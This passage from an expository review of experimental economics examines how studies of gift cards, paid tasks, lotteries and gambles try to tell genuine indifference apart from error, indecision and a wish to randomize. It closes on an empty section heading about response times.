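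Dohmen and Gerasimou used response times to separate the explanations, on the theory that people decide faster when their preferences are clear. The 15 people who fitted a weak order but not random utility took 10.3 seconds per decision on average, compared with 12.6 for the 65 who fitted both. They set the cut-off at 10.67 seconds, the median of the 15 people's average times. They counted the 40 of the 65 who were faster as more likely to have a fixed weak order, and the other 25 as more likely to have random utility.

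The cut-off cannot support this classification. It is the median for the 15 people used to set it, so seven of them must be slower than it. It would therefore assign 47% of them to random utility, a model their choices had already ruled out, compared with only 38% of the 65. It also classifies people who never switched lotteries, whose choices need no random element. Dohmen and Gerasimou present the split as an estimate and say that choosing between the two models needs more research.

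### What a perfect fit leaves open

Even for people with a perfect fit, the experiment often left much of the ordering undetermined. Participants saw 15 of the 120 menus of two or more lotteries that can be formed from seven. In the cases where Dohmen and Gerasimou report how many weak orders matched a person's merged choices, the number ranged from 3 to 173, with a mean of 92 and a median of 63.

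Simple examples reproduce both ends of this range. Suppose a person always chooses A1 when it is available, chooses D over A2, B1 and B2, and chooses B1 over B2 and C1 over C2. These choices don't determine how A2 compares with B1 or B2, or how C1 and C2 compare with anything except A1 and each other, so 173 weak orders are possible. Now suppose a person ties A1, D, B1 and B2 for first place and also ties C1 with C2. A2 could still rank above, below or level with the two C lotteries, so 3 weak orders are possible.

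A tie in a recovered ordering is therefore not always evidence that the person is indifferent. Two of the three most common orderings that Dohmen and Gerasimou display tie A2 with B1 or B2, although no participant saw A2 in the same menu as either. In the third ordering, the ties between B1 and B2 and between C1 and C2 reflect participants' switching between those lotteries.

For people without a perfect fit, it is also hard to tell how low a score must be to distinguish them from random choosers. The merged score averaged about 2 misses in 15 menus (1.74 among men and 2.13 among women). The April 2025 version gives a random-choice benchmark only for single rounds, where random choice is unlikely to produce a score of 0 or 1. After merging, at least a fifth of random choosers would score 2 or less, as calculated earlier.

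Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) retitled their paper *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* and last revised it in December 2025. In the latest version, they again report that about a quarter of people fitted a weak order throughout, and they mention no benchmark for merged choices in the abstract. The December 2024 version already gave the same 57.5% for the last round. In a study of other data, Akgün and Gerasimou discard any fit that random choosers could plausibly have matched. Applying that rule to the merged lottery choices would keep the 80 perfect fits but would probably remove many of the near misses.

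## Experiments in which people name several acceptable options

When people in the lottery experiment switched between two lotteries, Dohmen and Gerasimou had to infer from the other choices whether the two were tied. An experimenter can avoid this inference by letting people name every option they would be happy to receive. Each answer is then an acceptable set, so showing a menu once can reveal a tie, and the experimenter doesn't need to merge repeated choices.

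It is hard to give people a reason to answer truthfully in these experiments. Someone who is indifferent between two options loses nothing by naming only one, and naming both takes an extra click, while someone who is bored can name everything and move on. Two experiments tried to solve this with money. One fined people who abandoned their stated choices, and the other paid a small bonus for each option named. A third experiment offered an "indifferent" answer and showed each pair 45 times.

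### Gift cards and a fine for changing one's mind

Gerasimou ran the experiment with fines at St Andrews, on 62 people in January 2020 and 79 in September 2021. The six options were pairs of £10 gift cards for local supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants. Each card appeared in two of the six options, so some options were close substitutes. Participants saw all 15 menus of two options, all 20 menus of three and all 15 menus of four, once each and in random order. They could name as many options as they liked from each menu.

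Everyone started with £2.40. At the end, the computer drew one of the 50 menus at random, and the person received an option from it under these rules:

- A person who had named some of the options, but not all, now picked one from the menu. They kept the £2.40 if they had named that option earlier, and only £1.20 if they had not.
- A person who had named every option received one of them at random and kept the £2.40.

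The table shows what these rules mean for the menu {x, y, z}, depending on the person's true ranking.

| Options named | Outcome if x ≻ y ≻ z | Outcome if x ∼ y ≻ z |
|---|---|---|
| {x} | x and £2.40 | x and £2.40 |
| {y} | x and £1.20, or y and £2.40 | y and £2.40 |
| {x, y} | x and £2.40 | x or y, and £2.40 |
| {x, y, z} | a random option and £2.40 | a random option and £2.40 |

If someone ranks x and y as tied for best, naming both is optimal, but so is naming either one alone. Truthful reporting is therefore only *weakly optimal*. Gerasimou acknowledges this and notes that an indifferent person has no strict incentive to misreport.

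The rules also deter people from naming inferior options only when doing so would mean naming the whole menu, although Gerasimou describes them as a strict deterrent. In a menu of two, naming a second option always means naming the whole menu, so a person who prefers x but also names y has a 50% chance of receiving y. In a menu of three, a person with the ranking x ≻ y ≻ z can name both x and y, pick x at the end and keep the full £2.40. Naming y even benefits someone who suspects they might change their mind before the end, because it keeps y available at no loss of payment.

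The answers suggest that this mattered.

| Options in the menu | Named one | Named two | Named three | Named four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 16% | | |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 7% | |
| 4 | 29% | 41% | 27% | 3% |

People often named all the options but one, and seldom named them all. If everyone had answered exactly according to a weak order, with 16% of pairs tied on average, at most 38% of the three-option menus could have had exactly two best options, even with the ties near the top of people's rankings. People named two in 47%. Similarly, at most 22% of the four-option menus could have had exactly three best options, but people named three in 27%. Either people named inferior options in the larger menus, where they lost nothing by doing so, or they failed to report some ties in the pairs, where naming both options meant giving up the final choice. Both were possible under the rules.

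### How well weak orders fitted the gift-card choices

Gerasimou excluded three people who had named everything in every menu, because their answers were uninformative. In the 2022 analysis, the other 138 people's Houtman–Maks scores, with ties allowed, ranged from 0 to 28 out of 50 menus and averaged 10.8. Five people scored 0, which is a perfect fit, and half scored 10 or less.

Among 10,000 simulated people who named a random set of options from each menu, none scored below 25. But this benchmark is easy to beat, because a simulated person has only a 1 in 15 chance of naming the right set from a menu of four, compared with 1 in 4 for someone who picks one option at random when only one is best. Most real participants named just one option from pairs, so a simulation that matched how many options people named would probably have produced lower scores.

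Gerasimou set the cut-off at 15, well below the simulated minimum, and 100 people passed. Of these, 83 had at least one tie in their best-fitting ordering. The 100 people averaged 3.34 tied pairs. Six options form 15 pairs of different options, so about 22% of pairs were tied, though Gerasimou compares the average with 21 comparisons. Some of these ties come from orderings that fit loosely, since an ordering could fail to match a person's choices on 30% of the menus and still pass.

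People who named more options also tended to be less consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.34 between the average number of options named and the score. Slower people tended to be less consistent too (0.41). Neither pattern would have an obvious explanation if everyone who named several options had been reporting clear ties. Gerasimou suggests that some people who lacked clear preferences took longer and named more options unsystematically.

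### Three models of the person choosing

The 2025 revision, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, takes up that possibility. It includes people who could postpone a choice as well as people who had to choose, and compares three models:

- *Utility maximization.* The person has a weak order and names all the best options.
- *Undominated choice.* The person has incomplete preferences and names every option that nothing else on the menu beats.
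- *Dominant choice.* The person has incomplete preferences and chooses an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu. If there is no such option, they postpone the choice.

For example, someone might prefer x to z but be unable to compare y with either. The two models with incomplete preferences predict different answers from this person.

| Menu | Undominated choice | Dominant choice |
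|---|---|---|
| {x, z} | {x} | {x} |
| {x, y} | {x, y} | postpones |
| {y, z} | {y, z} | postpones |
| {x, y, z} | {x, y} | postpones |

No weak order could produce the answers in the middle column. If the person names both options from {x, y} and from {y, z}, then x ∼ y and y ∼ z, and therefore x ∼ z, but the person names only x from {x, z}. An experimenter who saw only the menu {x, y} would mistake this person's indecision for a tie.

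Together, the three models explained the choices of nearly 60% of people well, less than the 72% in the 2022 analysis, even though that analysis used fewer models. A stricter cut-off probably accounts for much of the drop, since only half of the 138 people in the earlier analysis missed 10 menus or fewer. On average, up to 19% of comparisons were ties, and incomplete preferences best explained the choices of 22% of people.

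### A cent for naming more tasks

In an experiment in Paris in 2017 and 2018, Bouacida (2021, *Identifying Choice Correspondences*) paid people to report ties among four tasks: adding numbers, correcting spelling, remembering letters and copying letters. People saw all 11 menus of two or more tasks at each of three bonus levels for reporting ties: nothing, 1 cent and 12 cents. The computer then drew one of these 33 decisions and randomly picked one of the tasks the person had named. At the end of the session, the person spent three minutes on that task, earning 10 or 30 cents for each correct answer.

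The bonus depended on the share of the menu that a person named. With a bonus level of ε, someone who named k tasks from a menu of n received

ε × k/n.

An indifferent person now has a strict reason to name every tied task, because this earns more money and cannot lead to a worse task. But the bonus also gives someone with a slight preference a reason to name both tasks. Suppose a person values the addition task d cents more than the copying task. At the 1-cent level, naming only addition from this pair earns a bonus of half a cent. Naming both earns another half cent but brings a 50% chance of getting the copying task, which costs d/2 on average. The person therefore names both when d is less than 1 cent, and at the 12-cent level when d is less than 12 cents.

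Bouacida made the bonus proportional to avoid a further bias. Under a flat bonus of ε per task, the person would name both tasks from the pair if d were less than 2ε. If the menu also contained a duplicate of the addition task, the threshold for including the copying task would rise to 3ε, so the duplicate could make someone name the copying task when they had left it out before. Under the proportional bonus, the threshold is ε in both menus.

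### Finding the acceptable set between two answers

Without a bonus, a person should name only tasks that are among the best, but may leave some of those out. With a bonus, they should name all the best tasks, but may add some that are slightly worse. If C₀(A) is the set named from menu A without a bonus and C₁(A) is the set named with the 1-cent bonus, the true acceptable set C(A) satisfies

C₀(A) ⊆ C(A) ⊆ C₁(A).

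If the two answers are the same, they give the acceptable set exactly. If they differ, the analyst can look for a weak order whose best options lie between them in every menu. Bouacida gives an example with three options:

| Menu | Named without a bonus | Named with a bonus | Best options if x ∼ z ≻ y |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | {x} | {x, y} | {x} |
| {x, z} | {x, z} | {x, z} | {x, z} |
| {y, z} | {z} | {z} | {z} |
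| {x, y, z} | {x} | {x, y, z} | {x, z} |

No weak order fits either set of answers exactly. Without a bonus, the person names both x and z from {x, z}, but only x from all three options. With a bonus, they leave out y from {y, z}, but include it when x is also available. Still, x ∼ z ≻ y is the only weak order within the bounds for every menu, because the answers to {x, z} establish a tie and those to {y, z} establish a strict preference.

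Of the 180 people in the main analysis, 33 gave the same answer with and without the bonus in every menu. Another 72 sometimes named more tasks with the bonus but never dropped a task they had named without it. The remaining 75 dropped a task in at least one menu, so the method could not bound all their acceptable sets. Most of them did so in only a few menus.

Bouacida also asked 51 people to choose exactly one task from each menu. The table compares the results and gives average ties only for people whose answers fitted a weak order.

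| Answers analysed | People who fitted a weak order | Average tied pairs, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One task per menu | 29 of 51 (57%) | 0, by assumption |
| Several tasks, no bonus | 79 of 180 (44%) | 1.65 |
| Several tasks, 1-cent bonus | 72 of 180 (40%) | 2.89 |
| Same answers with and without the bonus | 32 of 33 (97%) | 2.12 |
| Acceptable sets bounded in every menu | 66 of 72 (92%) | 2.08 |

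The high rates in the last two rows are partly due to selection, since someone who gives the same 11 answers twice is likely to be careful. It is also easier for a weak order to fit between two bounds than to match one set exactly. The average of 2.08 is a minimum, because Bouacida chose the compatible weak order with the fewest ties for each person.

Even so, letting people name several tasks revealed many ties that single choices had concealed. When Bouacida analysed the single choices without assuming that unchosen tasks were worse, a weak order fitted 80% of people, but 29% had exactly one tie and the rest had none. By contrast, when people could name several tasks and there was no bonus, only 15% always named just one.

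The ties also changed how popular each task looked. Among people whose single choices fitted a strict order, each task ranked first for only 21% to 31%. Among people who could name several tasks without a bonus and whose answers fitted a weak order, each task was among the best for at least half.

### What one cent changed

The 1-cent bonus raised the average number of ties from 1.65 to 2.89. Indifferent people may have failed to report all their ties without the bonus, or the bonus may have led people with slight preferences to name tasks they liked less. The average for people who gave the same answers both times is between these two averages, so Bouacida suggests that even 1 cent may have been too much. This inference assumes that those people are typical of the whole sample, which the selection described above makes doubtful.

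The bonus had a smaller effect on people who knew more about the tasks. Before choosing, some people read a short description, some also watched a video, and some also practised each task for a minute. In a regression that compared each person's answers with and without the bonus, a 1-cent bonus added about 1.8 ties for people who had only read the description, 0.8 for those who had watched the video and 0.45 for those who had practised. People who had never tried the tasks may have had little reason to expect one to suit them better than another, so a cent was enough to change their answers. Such ties reflect a lack of information and may disappear once people try the tasks.

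Bouacida also tested whether people's ties were intransitive, as in the coffee cup example. Allowing intransitive ties raised the share of people whose choices fitted the model from 44% to 45% without a bonus, and from 40% to 42% with a 1-cent bonus. If the only requirement is that strict preference be transitive, the model predicts the same answers as undominated choice with incomplete preferences, so in this experiment incomplete preferences explained the choices of hardly anyone whom a weak order did not. Gerasimou's 22% is not directly comparable, because that analysis also accepted approximate fits and included people who could postpone a choice.

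A much looser model did far better, fitting 88% of people without a bonus and 96% with a 1-cent bonus. It assumes that people have a weak order but also name tasks close enough to the best, where "close enough" can depend on the menu and the tasks being compared. Bouacida shows that some possible answers would not fit the model, but because it is looser, its good fit is weaker evidence for it. If it is right, someone who names two tasks from a menu may still strictly prefer one of them.

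### Forty-five chances to answer "indifferent"

Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, used gambles like those Tversky had used to look for cycles, but let people answer "indifferent" instead of naming one gamble. According to the dataset's R Documentation page, *regenwetter2012*, there were three sets of five gambles, and each person saw every pair in a set 45 times. Five gambles form ten pairs, so each person gave 450 answers per set.

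The researchers assumed that a person's preferences may vary from one showing to the next but always form a weak order. In their model, each time a pair appears, the person draws one of the 541 weak orders of five gambles from a fixed probability distribution, then names the gamble ranked higher in that order or answers "indifferent" if the two are tied. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober call these "strict weak orders" because they describe each order by its strict preferences, but the rankings are the same.

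Letting people answer "indifferent" separates two kinds of behaviour that Davidson and Marschak's definition treats alike. Someone who answers *a* on half the trials and *b* on the other half has changing strict preferences, even though each gamble has a choice probability of one half, while someone who always answers "indifferent" has a stable tie. The hypothesis that a person is indifferent between all the options can also no longer explain every pattern of answers, because it now predicts "indifferent" every time.

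A mixture of 541 orderings may sound flexible enough to fit any set of answers, but transitivity limits the possible frequencies. If a weak order ranks a strictly above c, it must rank a strictly above b, or b strictly above c, or both. Write P(a ≻ c) for the probability that the person names a as better than c. Every mixture of weak orders then satisfies

P(a ≻ c) ≤ P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c).

Suppose someone calls a better than b 10% of the time, b better than c 10% of the time, and a better than c 60% of the time. No mixture of weak orders can produce these answers, because any weak order that ranks a above c must also rank a above b or b above c, which limits the third figure to 20%. The drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar would also break this rule, by answering "indifferent" for neighbouring cups but naming a favourite between cups whose sugar content differs enough.

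The full test applies all such limits together. The frequencies of each person's answers form a point in 20 dimensions, two for each pair. The mixtures of weak orders fill a region of this space called a *polytope*, with the 541 weak orders at its corners. If a person's frequencies fall outside the region, the researchers check whether chance could explain the gap. With 45 showings, the observed frequency of an answer whose true probability is one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a small gap could be due to chance.

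Regenwetter and Davis-Stober found that the choices were consistent with varying weak orders, even for gambles of a type known for producing cycles. They concluded that researchers would do better to refine models based on weak orders than to develop new models of intransitive preference.

But a good fit doesn't show that people drew a new order each time. Birnbaum makes a related point about the earlier study by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in which people had to pick one gamble. They assumed a new draw for every choice, whereas Birnbaum and a co-author had assumed that people keep the same preferences throughout a block of trials and sometimes answer by mistake.

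Frequencies for separate pairs can also hide cycles. Suppose a person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a on half the days, and has the opposite preferences on the other days. Their preferences form a cycle every day, but overall they choose each option from each pair half the time. Someone whose preferences are a ≻ b ≻ c on half the days and c ≻ b ≻ a on the others would produce the same frequencies. An analyst can tell the two people apart only by looking at each day's answers together.

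Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), in *Individual differences in the algebraic structure of preferences*, compared mixtures of weak orders with a rival explanation, mixtures of *lexicographic semiorders*. Under a lexicographic semiorder, a person turns to a second feature only if the difference on the first is too small to matter. Tversky expected this kind of rule to produce cycles. Comparing the two models for each person is more informative than checking whether one of them fits, since both might fit the same answers.

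### Why the experiments found different numbers of ties

| Experiment and measure | Share of pairs tied |
|---|---|
| Gift cards, both options named from a pair | 16% |
| Gift cards, best-fitting orderings in the 2022 analysis | 22% |
| Gift cards, 2025 revision | up to 19% |
| Paid tasks, no bonus | 28% |
| Paid tasks, 1-cent bonus | 48% |
| Paid tasks, same answers with and without the bonus | 35% |

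The experiment with gambles has no comparable figure, because its model does not assign each person a fixed set of tied pairs. In the model, a person may be indifferent between two gambles one time they are shown and strictly prefer one the next time. The share of "indifferent" answers would therefore measure how often people feel indifferent, rather than how many pairs are permanently tied.

The bonus explains some of the difference between the other two experiments, but the paid tasks produced more ties even without it. One reason may be that the students knew the shops on the gift cards, while most people in Bouacida's experiment had not yet tried the tasks. The averages also cover different groups. Bouacida counted ties only for people whose answers fitted a weak order or could fit one within the bounds, while Gerasimou included people whose ordering failed to match their choices on up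 to 15 menus.

In the gift-card experiment, the best-fitting orderings contain more ties (22%) than people reported directly in the pairs (16%). The larger menus, which make up 35 of the 50, are a likely cause. People could name an extra option there without losing anything, which favours orderings with more ties. The 22% covers only the 100 most consistent people, whereas the 16% covers all 138. Less consistent people tended to name more options, so the gap might well be wider if both figures covered the same people.

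Both researchers also excluded people who named every option every time, who were the clearest candidates for total indifference. Counting the three whom Gerasimou excluded as totally indifferent would raise the 22% to about 25%. Counting the nine whom Bouacida excluded would raise the 48% under the 1-cent bonus to about 54%. But someone who names everything to finish quickly gives the same answers as someone who is indifferent, so neither researcher could tell which of these people were indifferent.

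## Telling indifference from error, indecision and deliberate randomizing

Suppose someone chooses between two concert tickets, a and b, on 20 occasions and takes each about half the time. A tie fits these choices well, but the person may have switched for another reason:

- *Error.* The person strictly prefers one ticket but sometimes picks the other by mistake.
- *Varying preferences.* The person has a strict preference on every occasion, but it is not always for the same ticket.
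- *Incomplete preference.* The person cannot rank either ticket above the other or call them equally good, and picks one because they have to.
- *A wish to randomize.* The person would rather leave the outcome to chance than settle on either ticket, and switches on purpose.

Someone buying a ticket for this person needs to know why the person's choices were inconsistent. If the person is indifferent between the tickets, either will do. If the person made mistakes, one ticket is better, and the buyer should try to find out which. If the person cannot rank the tickets, the choices are no guide to which one to buy, but more information about the concerts might help.

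Economists often describe both errors and varying preferences with a *random utility model*. The person takes a whenever

u(a) − u(b) + ε > 0,

where u is the average utility of each ticket and ε is a random term that takes a new value each time. An analyst can read ε as a mistake in judging the tickets or as a real change in taste. Either way, the person switches most when the two utilities are close, so the frequencies resemble those of a tie.

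Dominated lotteries help to separate the two readings. People who make random mistakes in judging utilities should often choose a dominated lottery that is only slightly worse, while people whose attitude to risk varies should never choose it, because it is worse under any attitude. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, had 103 students choose from each of 37 pairs of lotteries four times. Only four students switched on a pair in which one lottery slightly dominated the other. On the pairs with close utilities and no dominance, the average student switched about half the time. This counts against simple random mistakes, although people may spot a dominated lottery without judging its utility.

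### Adding a small bonus

Savage's suggestion of adding a small sum of money to one option gives a sharper test of indifference. After the person has chosen each ticket at least once from {a, b}, the experimenter adds 10p to b and shows the menu several more times, then moves the 10p to a and repeats this. An indifferent person should always take the ticket with the money.

The next table shows how often five imaginary people choose b as the bonus on it grows. For the two people whose choices follow a random utility model, ε has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £1. The undecided person chooses either ticket with equal probability unless one is better by more than £1.50. For the person who likes to randomize, taking b with probability p is worth an extra £2 × p(1 − p), so an even mix adds £0.50.

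| | No bonus | 10p | £1 | £2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers a by 50p but makes errors | 31% | 34% | 69% | 93% |
| Preferences vary, equal on average | 50% | 54% | 84% | 98% |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Likes to randomize | 50% | 52.5% | 75% | 100% |

Adding 10p to one ticket sharply changes only the indifferent person's choices. Ten showings are enough to detect this, even allowing one miss. An indifferent person who slips 5% of the time has a 91% chance of choosing the improved ticket at least nine times in ten, compared with 2% for someone who chooses it 54% of the time.

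The test is better at ruling out indifference than at confirming it. Someone who keeps alternating despite the bonus is probably not indifferent in the strict sense. But an undecided person may treat the 10p as a reason to choose, and then behave as an indifferent person would. A small bonus also doesn't separate error, indecision and deliberate randomizing, which all predict choice shares close to those without the bonus. Larger bonuses help, because an undecided person's choice shares stay at 50% and then jump, while those produced by error or deliberate randomizing change gradually.

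### Differences too small to notice

The cups of coffee described earlier go back to an example that R. Duncan Luce published in 1956. Luce proposed a *semiorder*, in which a person strictly prefers one option only if its advantage exceeds a threshold δ:

a ≻ b exactly when u(a) − u(b) > δ.

People don't notice differences of δ or less, so a small improvement need not break a tie, and ties need not be transitive. Someone with a threshold of £1.50 would produce the same row in the bonus table as the undecided person. A person who fails the test may therefore be indifferent in Luce's sense, with a threshold larger than the bonus.

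Adding a menu that offers b against b plus 10p can help tell these cases apart. Someone who cannot notice a difference of 10p should alternate in this menu too, whereas an undecided person should always take the extra money. Suppose the person takes the 10p here but still alternates between a and b, whichever of them has 10p added. No single threshold can explain this, because adding 10p to the better ticket, or to either if they are equal, creates a gap of at least 10p, which this person notices. Incomplete preference fits better, since 10p can settle a choice between identical tickets without settling one between tickets that are hard to compare.

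Duffy and Smith tested whether thick indifference is also random. They paid 113 people according to the length of the line they chose from each pair. The longer line was always 240 pixels and paid $10, and the payment fell by 33 cents for each pixel shorter. People saw each of 12 pairs five times when they had to choose a line, and five times when they could also let the computer flip a coin. Participants knew that one line in each pair was always longer.

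When the lines differed by one pixel, forced choices were right 49.7% of the time, so people evidently could not tell the lines apart. Yet they chose the coin flip in only 18.6% of the trials that offered it, and only one of the 113 people chose it all five times. Across all combinations of person and pair, people chose the coin flip at least once in 518 cases, and every time in only three of those. When the lines differed by 30 pixels and choosing the coin flip cost $5 on average, people chose it in 2% of trials.

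Someone with a fixed threshold may still choose the coin flip for the same pair of lines on some trials and not others, because they lose nothing by guessing when they cannot tell the lines apart. The experiment therefore shows that people express indifference inconsistently, but not that the indifference itself comes and goes.

### Indifference and indecision

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can reveal the difference between a tie and an inability to compare. Suppose a person has no strict preference between a and b. Under their approach, the person is indifferent only if a and b compare in the same way with every other option c:

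- a ≻ c exactly when b ≻ c, and
- c ≻ a exactly when c ≻ b.

Otherwise the person is undecided. The bonus test is a special case in which c is b plus 10p. Since c is better than b, an indifferent person must also rank c above a.

For an example without money, let c be a ticket to the same concert as b, but with a worse seat. The person prefers b to c and cannot compare a with either. Under the undominated-choice model described earlier, they accept both options from {a, b} and from {a, c}, only b from {b, c}, and a and b from {a, b, c}.

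These sets violate the weak axiom. The person accepts c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}, so the axiom requires them to accept c from {a, b, c} too. Eliaz and Ok relax this requirement. Under the weak axiom, an option must be acceptable in a menu if the person has accepted it elsewhere in the presence of *some* option that is acceptable in that menu. The relaxed axiom requires this only if the person has accepted it in the presence of *every* such option, though not necessarily all in one menu. The person never accepts c when b is available, so the sets above satisfy the relaxed axiom.

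The method depends on a suitable third option. If the only options are concerts a and b and a night at home, which the person likes less than either concert, then a and b compare in the same way with everything else. Eliaz and Ok's definition then classes the person as indifferent between the concerts even if they cannot compare them. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) adds that requiring ties to meet this definition places no further restriction on acceptable sets. Choices therefore cannot test the definition, which is partly a convention about what to call a tie.

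Ok and Tserenjigmid apply the definition to repeated choices, using the simple merging rule. They prove that choices from a standard random utility model, which adds noise to each option's utility, are always consistent with incomplete preferences. If the noise can be large enough to reverse any comparison, the person chooses each option some of the time, and the choices are also consistent with indifference among all the options. Telling noise from indecision therefore requires looking at the size of the choice probabilities, which this test ignores.

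### Letting people leave a comparison out

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) reports an online experiment in which more than 1,300 people compared lotteries and could report indifference and indecision separately. The lotteries' payouts depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from their answers, leaving out any comparison the person said they did not know how to rank. They then used the estimates to predict each person's choice in a question that person had not seen, and paid them according to the predicted choice.

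In the main sample, 39% of people used this option at least once, but it accounted for only about 3% of all comparisons, and about 7% among those who used it. They tended to use it for lotteries that were relatively far apart, which is not what one would expect if they were only reporting near-ties. When the lotteries were more complex and ambiguous, 76% of people used it at least once.

Nielsen and Rigotti also made the same people choose from the same pairs without the option of leaving any out. Violations of transitivity became far more common, and the earlier reports of indifference and indecision accounted for about a third of them. At least once, 95% of people stated a strict preference when they were free not to, then chose the opposite when they had to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti call this indirectly revealed incompleteness. The reversals are weak evidence of incompleteness, because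 occasional slips or changes of mind would also produce them. They were most common for pairs that other people said they could not rank, but people may also make the most mistakes on those pairs.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues charged people for putting off a choice. Participants chose from 26 menus of two to five headsets, and one group could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each person, and one person in four won a headset. In the 2018 version, a winner who had put off choosing from that menu lost 50p from an endowment of £8, and a winner who reversed an earlier choice lost £6. As in the lottery experiment, an indifferent person had no reason to put off choosing.

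Several findings fit incomplete preference. People who could put off choices were generally more consistent in the choices they made. For most people who deferred, the dominant-choice model described earlier explained their behavior better than a weak order did. Those who deferred also scored higher on an indecisiveness questionnaire, and among people who had to choose, indecisive people were more likely to be inconsistent.

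People may have other reasons for waiting. In the earlier version of the experiment, they could try the headsets before making their final choice, so paying £1 to wait could be a sensible way to learn more. The 2018 version removed this opportunity, but deferring cost only about half a penny on average, since each menu had a small chance of counting. People might pay that much just to avoid the effort of a hard comparison. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, add that people may defer because their preferences are unstable or because they like to keep their options open. They also object that Nielsen and Rigotti's payment rule does not give people a strict incentive to answer truthfully.

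### Separating a tie from hedging

Halevy and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by asking several questions at once. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and let them bet on which shape was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. In each of 12 rounds, a student answered three questions:

1. What chance of winning the prize would be as good as a bet on the left shape? The student could give one number or a range.
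2. What chance would be as good as a bet on the right shape?
3. Which shape would the student bet on? The student could also choose a mixture, by setting the probability of each bet.

If a student gave a range of 45% to 55% for the left shape, the computer might offer a lottery whose chance of winning fell inside that range. A coin flip then determined whether the student received the lottery or the bet.

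Someone who judges both shapes equally likely to be larger is indifferent, and should answer 50% to the first two questions and may mix in the third. But a person who dislikes unknown odds may mix to *hedge*, because an even mixture of the two bets wins half the time whichever shape is larger. Hedging is one reason to want to randomize, and it does not require incomplete preferences.

Even a person who likes to hedge is limited in the ranges they can give. Suppose a student gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes, and consider a lottery with a 55% chance of winning.

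1. The student accepts a coin flip between the left bet and the lottery when they could have had the lottery itself. If their preferences are complete, the coin flip must be at least as good as the lottery.
2. The same holds for a coin flip between the right bet and the lottery.
3. If the student likes to hedge, an even mixture of these two coin flips is also at least as good as the lottery.
4. This mixture gives the lottery half the time and each bet a quarter of the time. Exactly one of the two bets wins, so the overall chance of winning is ½ × 55% + ½ × 50% = 52.5%.

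The student would therefore have to consider a 52.5% chance of winning the prize at least as good as a 55% chance. Allowing incomplete preferences avoids this contradiction at the first step, because accepting the coin flip then shows only that the student does not strictly prefer the lottery.

Students mixed their bets in 63% of rounds. Of these rounds, 32% fitted indifference and 38% fitted complete preferences with a taste for hedging. The remaining 30% fitted neither, and Halevy and colleagues attribute them to incomplete preference. They regard this share as a minimum, since an undecided person may also give answers that fit a complete preference. But mistakes could make it too high, because a student who moves a slider carelessly can also give answers that fit neither. Among students who answered three easy rounds correctly, the share was 26% in the other rounds.

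The best evidence that the categories are meaningful is a comparison between a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas. Students identified the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But comparing the squares requires looking at only one side of each, while comparing the rectangles requires considering two.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
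|---|---|---|
| Answered 50% for both shapes | 50% | 18% |
| Gave a range for at least one shape | 32% | 54% |
| Fitted no complete preference, even with hedging | 19% | 28% |

Half the students treated the bets as equally good with squares, but many more could not put a single number on them with rectangles. An experiment that recorded only which shape students bet on would have missed this difference.

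### Paying for a coin flip

Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva reported in 2017 that people sometimes switch on purpose. Their 80 participants first saw ten pairs of lotteries three times each, with other pairs in between, and 90% of them switched on at least one pair. Later, after a warning that the questions would repeat, they saw seven of the pairs three times in a row, and 71% still switched at least once. When offered a coin flip that cost a little money, 29% chose it at least once.

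People are unlikely to forget their answer or change their tastes within a few seconds. An indifferent person might switch answers when a question is repeated immediately, but would have no reason to pay for the coin flip. The paid flips are therefore good evidence that some people like to randomize, at least when the experimenter points out the opportunity.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept this but doubt that it explains most ordinary switching. Agranov and Ortoleva had found that people switched mainly on "hard" pairs, and had argued that small differences in utility were not the whole explanation. But the lotteries in the hard pairs differed in average payoff by at most $7.25, and those in the "easy" pairs by at least $15, so both explanations predicted more switching on the hard pairs. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore added 30 pairs, most of them with differences in between. Across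 all 37 pairs, the students switched more often the closer the utilities were, as estimated from separate choices.

The same students then chose a mixture directly for each pair, with a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of the first lottery. They had already chosen from each pair four times, so their earlier choices could have matched any of these mixtures exactly. The students chose a 25%, 50% or 75% chance in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total, and their earlier choices matched it in only 15% of those cases.

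An exact match is a demanding test, because someone who wants a 50% mixture and tosses a mental coin each time will choose each lottery exactly twice in four showings only 37.5% of the time. For the mixtures the students requested, independent random choices would match about 41% of the time, but the observed rate was only 15%. In 61% of cases, students who asked for a mixture had earlier chosen the same lottery all four times. Most of them were apparently happy to mix when offered the chance, but had not been trying to do so before.

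Another experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offered 221 people seven pairs, each with the coin flip at four different prices.

| Price of the coin flip | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Free | 11.9% |
| 10p | 5.9% |
| 30p | 3.8% |
| 50p | 3.8% |

Demand for the flip halved when it cost 10p, as expected if many of the people who took the free flip were indifferent or nearly so. It fell only slightly as the price rose further, which suggests that a small group had a real preference for randomizing. Three quarters of the participants never paid for a flip, although people switched in 32% of cases when no flip was available. When asked afterwards, 31 people said they had noticed the repetitions and had not tried to be consistent. Twelve of them described changing their minds and ten described hedging.

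In a third experiment, the researchers halved all the prizes in some lotteries, which brings the utilities closer together. The share of free coin flips rose from 4.7% to 5.5%. This supports the idea that people randomize more when they are nearly indifferent, but the effect is small, and lower stakes also give people less reason to think hard.

### What response times add

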